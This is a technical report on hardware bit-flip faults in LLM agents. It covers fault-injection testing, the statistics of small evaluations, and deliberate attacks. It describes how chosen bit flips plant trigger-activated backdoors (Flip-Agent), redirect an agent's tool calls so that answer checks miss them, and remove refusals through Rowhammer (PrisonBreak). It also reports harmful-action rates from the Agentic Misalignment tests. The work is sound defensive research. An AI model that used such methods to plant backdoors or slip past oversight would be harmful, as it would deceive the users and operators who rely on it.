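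A call to an API may go to any GPU in the provider's fleet. If the provider's GPUs fail at the ByteDance rate and each defective one takes a month to find, about one GPU in 3,700 is defective at any moment. A single question to a chatbot is very unlikely to reach a defective GPU, but an agent that makes 40 model calls for one task, each of which may go to a different GPU, has about a 1 percent chance of reaching one at least once. Most of the calls that do will still return correct results, because many defects rarely cause errors. The failure rate comes from training runs and the month is an assumption, so the estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best, but it shows why long tasks deserve more protection than single answers.

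API customers can check the least. They see neither the weights nor the error logs, and cannot tell a flipped bit from a software bug or an unannounced change of model. The cause hardly matters to them, because their available responses are the same in each case. They can watch for changes in the answers, switch to another model, and keep the agent's powers small enough that a bad answer does limited harm.

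For some agents, the choice is partly legal. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, may provide this resilience, but the article does not require redundancy or specify a particular kind. The article separately requires resilience against outsiders' attempts to alter a system's behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which on a natural reading includes deliberate bit flips. Neither provision mentions hardware memory or sets an error rate.

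The duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that pays its owner's bills does not obviously fit any of the listed categories. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a provider has to check the current amended text for its deadline.

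## Measuring what random faults do to an agent

In fault injection, a tester deliberately damages a model, runs the agent on a set of tasks, and compares the results with those of an undamaged model. Rubey and colleagues published the first systematic study of this kind on LLM agents in October 2026. They ran 218 tasks from three benchmarks a total of 6,814 times, more than 2,400 times with undamaged weights and more than 4,300 times with a fault. All the failure rates below come from runs with an injected fault. Operators should expect far lower rates in ordinary use, where nearly every run takes place on sound hardware.

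### Setting up the test

A tester first has to decide which kind of fault to imitate. For each faulty run, Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. Every model call in the run used the damaged weight, while the tools, the agent program and the simulated environment remained sound. The researchers chose two bits because ECC repairs a single flip. But on a card with ECC switched on, a double flip would normally stop the program, so the experiment better fits memory without ECC, where single flips are more common than double ones. The choice between one flip and two may not matter much. Huang and colleagues tried both in Phi-3.5-mini, and its average score over 13 benchmarks was 63.97 percent with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92 percent with two.

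A tester can instead imitate a defective arithmetic unit by injecting faults into the GPU's instructions. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* describes an extension of NVBitFI, an existing tool for injecting such faults. The extension flips a bit in a register when a chosen type of instruction runs, and can do so several times in one run. Nobody appears to have tested whole agents this way.

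Flipping bits in a weight takes only a few lines of code. The program treats the weight's 16 bits as an integer and combines them with a mask, a second 16-bit number that has a 1 at every position to be flipped. The operation, exclusive-or, reverses those bits and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying the same mask again restores the weight. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, likewise flipped the bits back after each run, which is much faster than reloading the model. The tester should log the layer, the position and the old and new values, and then read the weight back. If the write failed without an error message, the run contained no fault, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the fault was harmless.

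The agent then has to carry out whole tasks. For the bill-paying assistant, a task runs from the user's request to the entry in the bank's ledger. The bank must be simulated, with a fresh ledger for every run. AgentDojo, one of the three benchmarks, uses this kind of setup, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents the version that Rubey and colleagues used. The banking tasks include paying a bill from a file, and ordinary code checks the final state of the environment, so no language model has to judge the result. HomeBench gives the model smart-home commands to answer in a single turn. Agentic Misalignment places the model in a fictional company and gives it an opportunity to do harm. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B for comparison.

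Clean runs need repeating as much as faulty ones, because an agent's behavior varies between runs even without faults. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, though the setup had not changed. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, did not help. Small numerical differences on the server could make two runs diverge, often within the first few percent of their tokens. Yamamoto and Matsuura got identical outputs in 60 runs, but they were testing single answers in a tightly controlled setup.

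Tasks that the sound agent nearly always completes show damage best. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 52.9 percent of its tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. If a damaged agent fails a task that the sound agent solves half the time, that failure is weak evidence of damage. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with languages that their models handled poorly. The models already scored close to chance, so faults had almost no measurable effect.

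Rubey and colleagues ran each task 8 to 13 times without faults and 15 to 25 times with a new random fault each time. They recorded whether the agent completed the task, how many tokens and turns it used, and whether it did anything harmful.

### How the agents failed

The table gives the results on AgentDojo, the only one of the three benchmarks in which an agent takes several turns and so has a chance to correct itself.

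| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after malformed calls | Tasks completed, clean → faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0% → 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0% → 28.4% |

#### Token storms

In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from one, partly because a storm contains no valid action and AgentDojo ends a run when a turn makes no progress. A different agent program might have tried again, but it would have used the same damaged weight.

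Because every run had a new fault, the 11.3 percent storm rate for Qwen3.6-27B could mean two things. Any fault might cause a storm in about one task out of nine, or one fault out of nine might cause a storm in almost every task. An operator would notice the second kind of fault within minutes because the assistant would stop paying bills, but occasional storms could go unnoticed for weeks.

The odds of hitting the highest exponent bit give some support to the idea that a few bad faults cause most of the storms. Two bits chosen at random from 16 include that bit 12.5 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues, who used the same two-bit weight faults on single answers, found that this bit caused more distorted output than any other. They report distortion, such as repeated or meaningless tokens, in 13.28 percent of outputs after memory faults on a set of school maths problems. Both this figure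 and the 11.3 percent are close to 12.5 percent. But the other two models had far fewer storms, so the highest exponent bit can't be the whole explanation. Running each of a few dozen faults on every task would show whether a few of them cause most of the storms.

#### Malformed tool calls

A malformed tool call breaks the format that the tool requires. For example, the bill-paying assistant might write the amount as "84.20 euros" where the tool accepts only a number. Rubey and colleagues saw agents repair such calls in two ways. Some noticed that their intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others checked their call against the tool's schema (the formal description of its arguments), found the mismatch and rewrote the call. An experiment that stopped at the model's first output would have counted all of these calls as failures.

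Faults may have little to do with Qwen3.8-27B's high malformed-call rate of 61.4 percent. Rubey and colleagues don't report the rate for runs without faults, so the model may produce many malformed calls anyway. It also completed slightly more tasks with a fault than without one, which would be odd if faults had spoiled most of its calls.

It is unclear what the 61.4 percent measures, because the caption of the published table defines it as a share of faulty runs and the text defines it as a share of all tool calls. If the caption is right, 61.4 percent of runs contained a malformed call. Only 25.9 percent of those runs succeeded, so they contributed 15.9 percentage points to the overall success rate. Even if every other run had succeeded, the total would be 38.6 + 15.9 = 54.5 percent, which is less than the 57.0 percent reported. The caption's definition therefore contradicts the reported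 success rate, unless the two published tables cover different runs. The definition in the text avoids this contradiction. The results show that agents sometimes repair a malformed call, but not how many of the malformed calls were caused by a fault.

The storm rates also have no clean-run rates to compare with. If storms occurred in 11.3 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's runs regardless of the task, and never in clean runs, they alone should have cut the 56.0 percent completion rate by 11.3 percent of its value, or 6.3 points. The reported drop was 3.7 points. The difference could be due to chance, to storms in clean runs, or to storms occurring mostly on tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

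#### Well-formed wrong actions

Some damaged agents wrote fluently and made perfectly formatted tool calls with the wrong content. Rubey and colleagues give examples such as a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and an escalation sent to the wrong place. The payment of 842 euros is also a failure of this kind. It is the most dangerous of the three kinds of failure because no error message follows.

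The study describes such actions as few but gives no count. Counting them is hard because a tester has to establish what the right action was and whether the agent would have taken it without the fault. It also takes many runs. If one faulty run in 100 ends in a wrong payment, a tester needs about 300 faulty runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If 100 faulty runs produce no wrong payment, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

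Research on single answers suggests that plausible errors are common. In most of the settings that Sun and colleagues examined on the school maths problems, the majority of wrong answers after a fault were fluent and only subtly wrong. However, this research has the same gap, because they counted every answer that differed from the correct one as corrupted, including mistakes that the sound model would have made.

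An easier way to study what happens after a wrong action is to insert the error directly, without a hardware fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) puts a wrong argument that still fits the schema into a tool call and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. For the bill-paying assistant, a tester could change 84.20 to 842 in one call and see whether the agent notices when it reads the receipt. This does not show how often a flipped bit produces such a call. It also overstates how well an agent with a corrupted model would catch the error, because the model reading the receipt in this test is undamaged.

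### The cost in tokens

On HomeBench, faults lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 75.6 to 71.4 percent but raised its average output by 51.3 percent, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen a modest effect. Output rose by 31.7 percent on Agentic Misalignment and by 38.0 percent across all three benchmarks together.

At most 4 percent of the additional tokens can have gone into successful repairs, although Rubey and colleagues attribute the increase to recovery. In their data, runs with token storms accounted for 96.0 percent of the additional tokens, and no agent ever recovered from a storm. On HomeBench, the model has only one turn, so it could not make the kind of repair seen on AgentDojo.

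Median token use rose by only 3.8 to 16.6 percent, so a typical faulty run used slightly more tokens than a clean one, while a few runs used far more. If the output limit were 16,000 tokens, storms in six out of 100 runs would add about 860 tokens to the average, roughly the increase on HomeBench. The number of tokens a fault adds therefore depends heavily on the operator's output limit, and test reports should include that limit along with the mean and the median.

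Using fewer tokens and turns can also be a sign of failure. On AgentDojo, output rose only 5.6 percent, while input tokens fell 3.5 percent and the number of turns fell 5.1 percent. The researchers' inspection of the runs suggests that storms were again responsible, because they ended runs that would otherwise have continued.

### Prompt injection and harmful actions

On average, random faults hardly changed how often a prompt injection succeeded. The results for harmful actions were less consistent.

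| Measure, clean → faulty | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections (AgentDojo) | 32.7% → 32.5% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.3% → 49.7% |
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 33.3% → 42.2% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 5.6% → 4.5% |
| Harmful according to a classifier (Agentic Misalignment) | 38.9% → 46.7% | 11.1% → 6.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

For the injection figures, Rubey and colleagues compared pairs of clean and faulty runs, counting only those in which the agent encountered the injected text and completed the user's task. Without this restriction, an agent that broke down before reading the malicious email would have counted as secure. But the restriction may also hide part of the effect, because a pair drops out of the comparison if the damaged agent follows the injected instruction and abandons the user's task.

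Absolute rates on these benchmarks also depend on the software around the model. With the same attack, GPT-4o fell for 47.69 percent of injections in the original AgentDojo and 31.4 percent in the Inspect Evals version. A clean rate from a public leaderboard therefore can't replace clean runs in the tester's own setup.

#### What 18 runs can show

The rise in harmful actions from 33.3 to 42.2 percent is less worrying than it looks because it may rest on only 18 clean runs. All the clean percentages for Agentic Misalignment are multiples of one eighteenth (5.6 percent is 1/18, 11.1 is 2/18, 33.3 is 6/18 and 38.9 is 7/18). That suggests 18 clean runs per model, which is hard to reconcile with the stated 8 to 13 clean runs for every task. Perhaps there were 18 variants of the scenario and repeated runs of each always gave the same result, but then the sample is still effectively 18. The faulty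 percentages for Qwen3.6-27B fit 90 runs (38/90 and 42/90).

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with so few runs, because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and found that such intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, an interval that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. For yes-or-no results they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of runs, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

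[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Six harmful runs out of 18 without faults give a confidence interval from 16 to 56 percent, and 38 out of 90 with faults give one from 33 to 53 percent. Together, these put the effect of faults on the rate of harmful runs between a decrease of 16 percentage points and an increase of 29. For the models with one harmful run out of 18 without faults, the interval is 1 to 26 percent, so their apparent improvement under faults could also be chance. These results don't show that faults make a model more harmful, but they don't rule out a large effect.

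The scenarios are also extreme. Anthropic explains in *Agentic Misalignment* that it deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals. An agent that pays bills will rarely face such a choice. But it is useful in a test for the rate of harmful actions without faults to be well above zero, because a fault can then raise or lower it.

#### One fault on every task

An average can hide individual faults that do serious harm. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to obey an injected instruction, and ran the model with that fault on all the AgentDojo samples. Injections succeeded in 43.0 percent of cases, up from 31.0 percent, while user task completion went from 56.0 to 58.0 percent. On the Slack tasks, in which the agent reads and sends workplace messages, injection success rose from 57.0 to 92.0 percent.

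The Slack result is probably not due to chance, even though Slack stood out among several groups of tasks. According to Inspect Evals, that part of the benchmark has 20 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which makes 100 combinations. If the researchers ran each combination once, the Wilson intervals are far apart, at 47 to 66 percent and 85 to 96 percent.

But the researchers chose this fault because it had already caused harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting an agent's best run after looking at the results. Selecting the worst fault this way introduces the opposite bias. The experiment shows that a random two-bit fault can make an agent much easier to manipulate while it continues to do its job, but it doesn't measure how many faults do this. Since the average barely moved, such faults must be rare, or other faults that make injections fail must offset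 them. Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing, say, 50 faults at random before looking at any results, running each on the full set of tasks, and publishing all 50 attack rates.

### How many runs a test needs

The size of the smallest effect that matters determines the number of runs. For independent runs, a common formula for the number needed on each side, clean and faulty, is

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

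where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the clean and faulty rates. It gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Difference to detect | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed fall from 56 to 46 percent | about 390 |
| HomeBench accuracy falls from 75.6 to 71.4 percent | about 1,700 |
| AgentDojo completion falls from 56.0 to 52.3 percent | about 2,800 |
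| Wrong payments rise from 1 to 3 percent | about 770 |

The clean completion rates on AgentDojo (56.0, 51.0 and 32.0 percent) are all whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 clean runs per model. With 100 runs, the confidence interval around 51 percent is 41 to 61 percent, so the apparent gain of Qwen3.8-27B under faults is well within sampling error. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation.

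A tester with a limited budget can get more out of each run by comparing the clean and faulty results task by task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in an agent's scores into differences between tasks, because some are harder, and differences between repeated runs of one task. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is roughly

( σ²_between + σ²_within / *T* ) / *n*.

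Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from both differences between tasks and variation between repeated runs, while adding repeats reduces only the latter. Once each task has a reasonable number of repeats, adding new tasks therefore helps more. If the clean and faulty runs use the same tasks, subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the difference in difficulty.

The results of fault tests also vary with the choice of fault. A thousand runs with the same flipped bits measure that fault's effect well but reveal very little about faults in general. If each run uses a different fault, the results give a good average but cannot show whether a few faults do all the damage. To learn both the average and whether a few faults dominate, an operator has to draw a moderate number of faults and run each on many tasks.

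### Which bits, layers and phases matter

Tests of single model outputs need much less computing time than agent runs, so researchers have done far more of them. Sun and colleagues injected over 13 million faults, using about 4,800 GPU-hours. Performance fell by 2.28 percent on average and by 13.09 percent in the worst case, when Qwen2.5-7B solved school maths problems with a damaged weight.

Damaged weights again did more harm than wrong intermediate values, because a wrong weight affects every token. While the model reads its prompt, a layer multiplies a table of activations, with one row per token, by a table of weights. A wrong weight therefore corrupts a whole column of the result, and the next layer spreads the error to all its outputs. A wrong intermediate value at first corrupts only one token's row, and the normalisation step that follows, which rescales each row, often dampens the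 error before it can reach other tokens.

Both kinds of fault did the most damage when they hit the highest exponent bit. Flips in the fraction bits never produced distorted output, but some produced subtly wrong answers. Integer weights were again the most robust and bfloat16 the most vulnerable, so a tester should run the model in the format the operator uses. Size made no clear difference among five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, which suggests that results from small models may carry over to larger ones in the same family.

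Huang and colleagues compared faults in different parts of the model. A model is a stack of similar blocks, and Phi-3.5-mini has 32. When they injected wrong intermediate values into one of the first 29 blocks, accuracy on a science quiz stayed between 81.26 and 82.21 percent. It fell to between 80.16 and 80.39 percent when they injected them into one of the last three. Later blocks can correct an error from an early one, but an error near the end affects the choice of the next token almost directly.

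The most sensitive part of the last block was the layer that compresses a long list of numbers back to the model's normal width. Faults there cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.00 to 76.78 percent. The layer that does the reverse was the least sensitive. According to the researchers, expansion spreads an error over many numbers, where it averages out, while compression concentrates it.

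Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, have an additional weak point in the router, a small component that chooses which groups of weights, or experts, process a token. Sun and colleagues planted weight faults in the routers of one such model, and 78.6 percent of the faults changed the choice of experts. The output also changed in nearly half of those cases. Routers make up less than 0.1 percent of the weights, according to Huang and colleagues, so a random fault will seldom hit one.

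The timing of a fault also matters. On the same yes-or-no questions, a wrong intermediate value reduced accuracy to 82.71 percent if it arose while the model was reading the prompt and to 79.35 percent if it arose while the model was choosing its first output token. A fault made no difference once the model had written its answer. An agent goes through both sensitive phases repeatedly, because the model reads new text and begins a new output after every tool result. The first tokens of that output may decide whether the agent calls a tool and which one it calls. No experiment has yet compared the effects of faults in different phases of an agent's run.

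### Why long reasoning suffers more

In tests by Sun and colleagues, faults reduced performance by an average of 3.2 percent on tasks where the model writes out its answer, compared with 1.65 percent on multiple-choice tasks. Performance fell most on maths problems, by 3.85 percent. A fault can shift the scores of all the options in a multiple-choice test without changing which one scores highest, but in a worked solution each token becomes part of the input for the next. In one example, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step, and the model continued from that error with arithmetic that looked correct but led to a wrong result.

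A longer answer gives such an error more chances to occur. If a damaged weight had a 0.1 percent chance of spoiling any given token, an answer of 10 tokens would contain a spoiled token 1 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens 63 percent of the time. Some tokens matter more than others, though. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one maths solution. Nearly all the answers remained correct at most steps, but accuracy fell by up to 10 percent at two of them. The researchers suspect that such steps contain a number or a turn in the argument. In the bill-paying assistant's run, the digits of the amount and the account number are probably tokens of this kind.

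Yet written reasoning also protects a model. Sun and colleagues gave two models the same maths problems with and without an instruction to output only the final answer. The models withstood faults better when they could write out their reasoning, because they sometimes corrected a wrong step. Problems that need many steps offer more places to go wrong, but for a given problem, writing out the steps gives the model a chance to correct errors. An agent can also use tool results, which come from outside the damaged model, but it cannot reverse a payment the way it can correct a reasoning step.

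In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how the type of failure changes with the number of flipped bits, using models with 1 to 8 billion weights on competition maths and programming. At low error rates, most wrong answers were fluent but illogical. As the rate rose, some maths answers switched between languages or broke off early, and at high rates the models produced meaningless or repeated tokens. For programming the change was abrupt, and all the failures were meaningless tokens above an error rate of one bit in a billion. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate means about 112 flipped bits, many more than the two in the agent study.

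At the lowest rate in this range, one flipped bit in a trillion, most of the illogical answers must be the model's ordinary mistakes. A model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights has 24 billion bits, so only about one run in 40 would contain a flipped bit. As with the malformed tool calls, interpreting these results requires a count of the same failures in clean runs.

A tester who knows which places are sensitive can use expensive agent runs more efficiently. When each fault flips two random bits in a bfloat16 weight, 17.5 percent of faults hit only the fraction, where they usually do little. Instead of drawing all faults at random, the tester can divide them into groups, test each group separately, and weight the results by how often each group occurs. Suppose 80 of 100 runs fail with faults that include the highest exponent bit, and 2 of 100 fail with other faults. One eighth of all two-bit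 faults include that bit, so the estimated failure rate for a random fault is 0.125 × 80 + 0.875 × 2 = 11.75 percent. Without the weights, the 200 runs would give 41 percent.

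## Assessing what a deliberate fault can make an agent do

The failure rates in the previous section are averages over random faults. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip will look for the worst fault, which may be too rare for random tests to hit. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits. Suppose that flipping any one of 1,000 of them would make the bill-paying assistant pay the wrong supplier. Flipping one random bit per run would hit one of them about once in 64 million runs, but the largest agent study so far had about 4,300 faulty runs.

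In that study, Rubey and colleagues accidentally found a mild example of the problem. The single fault that made one model more open to prompt injection barely changed the average. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for a more harmful fault on their own computer before touching the victim's server.

A deliberate fault can also make the model misbehave only when a certain word, called the trigger, appears in its input. A tester who happened to hit such a fault would still record a normal run unless one of the test tasks contained the trigger.

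### What Flip-Agent can change

The main evidence on agents is Flip-Agent, an attack that Wang and colleagues presented at the Design Automation Conference in 2026. The attacker picks a trigger that will appear without his help, either in the user's request or in text the agent reads during the task. He then chooses between two targets.

One target is the agent's final answer. Let *f*(*q*) be the sound agent's answer to a request *q*, *f*′(*q*) the damaged agent's answer, and *T*(*q*) the answer the attacker wants. He aims for

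*f*′(*q*) = *T*(*q*) if the trigger appears, and *f*′(*q*) = *f*(*q*) otherwise.

When the trigger is "sneakers", the agent responds to a request for sneakers by recommending Adidas sneakers and answers other requests normally. The trigger can also come from a tool's output instead of the user's request. If a search tool returns a list that includes Nike, Adidas and Puma, the word "Adidas" can set off the fault.

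The other target is the agent's choice of tool. When the trigger appears, the agent calls the attacker's preferred tool from several that do the same job, but its final answer to every request stays the same (*f*′(*q*) = *f*(*q*)). In an example from Wang and colleagues, a shopping agent searches Alibaba's platform instead of Walmart's and still recommends the same product. The attacker gains traffic, inflated usage figures or a copy of what users search for.

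In the bill-paying assistant, the trigger could be "City Energy". A fault that steers the answer would send the money to the wrong account. A fault that redirects a tool call might make the assistant look up City Energy's account number in a directory run by the attacker. The payment would still be correct, but the attacker would learn who pays whom.

Checking only the agent's answers will miss a redirected tool call, because the fault is designed to leave the answer unchanged. Comparing the bank's ledger with the invoices would not reveal it either. The tool log records the call, but each entry looks legitimate because the agent is allowed to use that tool. To spot the redirection, an investigator would have to know how often an uncorrupted agent chooses each tool in the same situation.

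Either attack needs to change only one stage of the agent's work, because each stage accepts the output of the one before it. If the stage that narrows down a product search favours Adidas, the later stages can rank and summarise Adidas products without making any errors themselves. To redirect a tool call, the attacker needs to affect only the stage that chooses the tool. The same weights may serve every stage, so "one stage" here means one kind of input, not a separate part of the memory. A reviewer who examines only the last stage may find nothing wrong if, for example, that stage correctly copied an account number that an earlier stage got wrong.

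### How often the attacks succeeded

Wang and colleagues tested steering an agent's answers on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and redirecting its tool calls on ToolBench, where an agent completes tasks by calling outside services. For each benchmark they used six open models with 3 to 13 billion weights in an 8-bit format, and allowed 50 bit flips. On WebShop they chose the favoured vendor at random and took the trigger from ordinary product words such as "shirts". They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

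Success is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the agent chose the attacker's vendor or tool. On WebShop, clean agreement is the share of inputs without the trigger for which the damaged agent gave the same final output as the original. On ToolBench, clean agreement also counts inputs with the trigger, because the answer should never change on that benchmark. For comparison, the researchers adapted three older attacks on image-recognition models.

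| Target | Success | Best older attack | Clean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, trigger in the user's prompt | 92.6–99.2% | 61–89% | 90–100% |
| Final answer, trigger in an intermediate step | 22.2–94.4% | 11–72% | 75–95% |
| Choice of tool | 67.3–100% | 63–100% | 90–98% |

Attackers don't need Flip-Agent, the new method, to redirect a tool call. On three of the six models, the best older attack came within about four percentage points of it. For steering answers, which bits were flipped mattered far more than how many. When the researchers kept the budget of 50 flips but chose the bits more crudely, success with a trigger in the prompt fell to between 5.6 and 29.6 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, Flip-Agent came close to its maximum success rate with about 40 flips, while the older attacks still trailed it with 100 flips. An assessor therefore learns little from the number of flips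 an attacker could cause without also asking how freely the attacker could choose the bits.

An undamaged agent would sometimes pick the attacker's vendor anyway, but the published tables don't include how often. That rate was probably low in several cases, because the weakest older attack scored zero on one WebShop model and on three of the ToolBench models.

The tests also look small. All six success rates for triggers in an intermediate step are multiples of one eighteenth, and all the clean-agreement figures on WebShop are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 18 inputs with the trigger and 20 without. If so, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 9 to 45 percent for the lowest success rate (4 of 18) and 76 to 99 percent for a clean agreement of 19 in 20. The five repetitions narrow these ranges only if they used different inputs. The main result still holds, because chance doesn't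 explain success above 90 percent on all six models, but this makes the claim of stealth less certain. At the lowest clean agreement, 75 percent, a quarter of ordinary requests got a different result, although some of that may be normal variation between runs.

#### Why long inputs weakened the attack

Success was lower when the trigger appeared in an intermediate step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the input, which on Llama-3.1-8B could be more than seven times as long in an intermediate step as the user's prompt. A model weighs all the words in its input against one another, so a single trigger word has less influence on the output in a longer input.

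The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary input length alone. Long inputs are also not a reliable protection. AgentLM-7B, a model trained for agent tasks, still followed the trigger in 94.4 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent for a DeepSeek model of similar size. The bill-paying assistant may read 50,000 tokens before it pays, but the user's request is short, and the attacker can choose a trigger word that appears in it.

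### Shielding the most critical bits

Protecting the most important bits did little to stop Flip-Agent when Wang and colleagues tested this defence. They gave the defender advantages no real defender would have, assuming it knew exactly which bits the attack relied on and could make them impossible to flip. They then ran the attack without those bits. With 50 bits blocked, success rates with a trigger in the prompt ranged from 92.0 to 98.1 percent. With 100 blocked, they still ranged from 90.5 to 95.2 percent, and no model's rate had fallen by more than five points.

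Blocking 100 bits failed as a defence because the attacker could use other bits almost as well. In a model with 64 billion bits, those 100 are only one in every 640 million. A vendor's claim to protect a list of "critical weights" is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from a deliberate fault. A defence has to protect all the weights or catch the agent's wrong action later.

### From edited weights to real memory

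Wang and colleagues do not report any bit flips in physical memory. They ran their experiments on A100 GPUs, whose memory (HBM) has so far withstood the published Rowhammer attacks. Their results show what an agent does once the chosen bits have changed, but not whether an attacker could change them.

The main difficulty is flipping exactly the bits the attacker wants, which the threat model assumes he can do. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of Rowhammer attacks on neural networks, cites a finding that only 0.05 percent of memory cells are vulnerable, and they lie in different places on every device. It concludes that a perfect match between the bits an attacker wants to flip and the bits he can flip is impossible. Hammering also flips other bits, which can overwhelm the intended effect.

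The best evidence that an attacker can work within these limits is *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024), which changed between 5 and 25 bits in ten open models so that they would answer requests they had been trained to refuse. The intact models gave harmful answers to an average of 9 percent of 159 harmful requests. After the bit flips, they did so for 80 to 98 percent, depending on the model. Their accuracy on a set of standard tests of general ability fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

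The researchers edited the weights in software in that experiment, then repeated it with Rowhammer on an RTX A6000, a card with GDDR6 memory. They found only ten cells that would flip in the part of the memory they examined, but by using two of them repeatedly, they made between 19 and 25 changes in each of five models. Every planned flip succeeded, and the share of harmful answers rose to between 69 and 91 percent.

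The test required that the attacker share the GPU with the victim and know the model's weights, that ECC be off, and that the server move idle models out of GPU memory and back. The models also used a 16-bit floating-point format, and the flips in both cells hit the highest exponent bit. The 8-bit weights in the Flip-Agent experiments may have no such bit, so the result does not carry over directly. The scarcity of vulnerable cells is now a smaller obstacle, however, because GPUThor produces far more flips on the same type of card.

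Nobody appears to have used real memory flips to steer an agent's answer or redirect its tool calls. An intruder who already controls the server has little need for them. He can write new values to GPU memory through software, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, and is not limited to 50 flips or to weak cells.

#### How much the attacker must know

Flip-Agent requires full knowledge of the weights and of the agent's workflow. For an open model, anyone can download the weights. Coalson and colleagues found that a company is only partly protected if it trains an open model further and keeps the result private. They chose bits on one model and flipped the same bits in a related model. When the two models differed only in the last stage of training, 70 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 87 percent when the researchers chose the bits on the target itself. The success rate was 49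 percent for a pair that shared only the architecture and the initial training, and below 20 percent for more distantly related models. A commercial model with secret weights and no public relative is much harder to attack this way.

The Flip-Agent study is also limited to small models, the largest with 13 billion weights. Size alone may offer little protection, since 18 bit flips raised the rate of harmful answers to 98 percent in the largest PrisonBreak model, which had 70 billion weights. The Flip-Agent study also tested only single agents and leaves systems of several agents to later work.

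PrisonBreak measures single answers, not actions. A fault that stops an agent from refusing matters when someone asks it to do something harmful, such as when a dishonest employee tells the bill-paying assistant to disguise a payment. This fault is easier to notice than a triggered one because the model stops refusing however the request is worded, so a few harmful test requests would reveal it.

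The defences that Coalson and colleagues tried worked well only against an attacker who did not know about them. Keeping each weight within its layer's original range cut harmful answers from 87 to 10 percent, but the figure rose to 70 percent when the attacker chose which bits to flip with that limit in mind. Adding an instruction to consider the user's intention before answering cut harmful answers from 89 to 8 percent, but an attacker who planned for the instruction brought them back to 89. When a defence is reported to stop a bit-flip attack, an assessor should ask whether the attacker in the test knew about it.

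### What other attacks add

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, showed that a fault can make a model give a chosen false answer to a particular question. After 3 to 14 flips, models of 8 to 14 billion weights named the wrong first president of the United States and the wrong highest mountain. A false answer that the model already found somewhat plausible took 1 to 3 flips per question, while an invented name took 8 or 14. By analogy, it may be easier to make the bill-paying assistant confuse two suppliers it knows than to make it pay a stranger. Protecting only the output layer did not stop the attack on Qwen3-8B either, although the attack then needed 5 to 17 flips instead of about 4.

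The evidence from TFL is narrow, because the researchers tested only those two questions. The side effects were larger than one would expect from so few flips. Qwen3-8B answered about half of a set of trivia questions correctly after the attack, compared with about two thirds after 50 flips from PrisonBreak. Guo and colleagues also set up Rowhammer on a desktop computer's main memory, not on a GPU, but they report no separate success rate for it.

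A fault can change a model's attitude to a whole topic, without depending on a particular word or question. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a few bit flips in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*. In their shopping scenario, the model favours Coca-Cola and criticises Pepsi however the user phrases the request.

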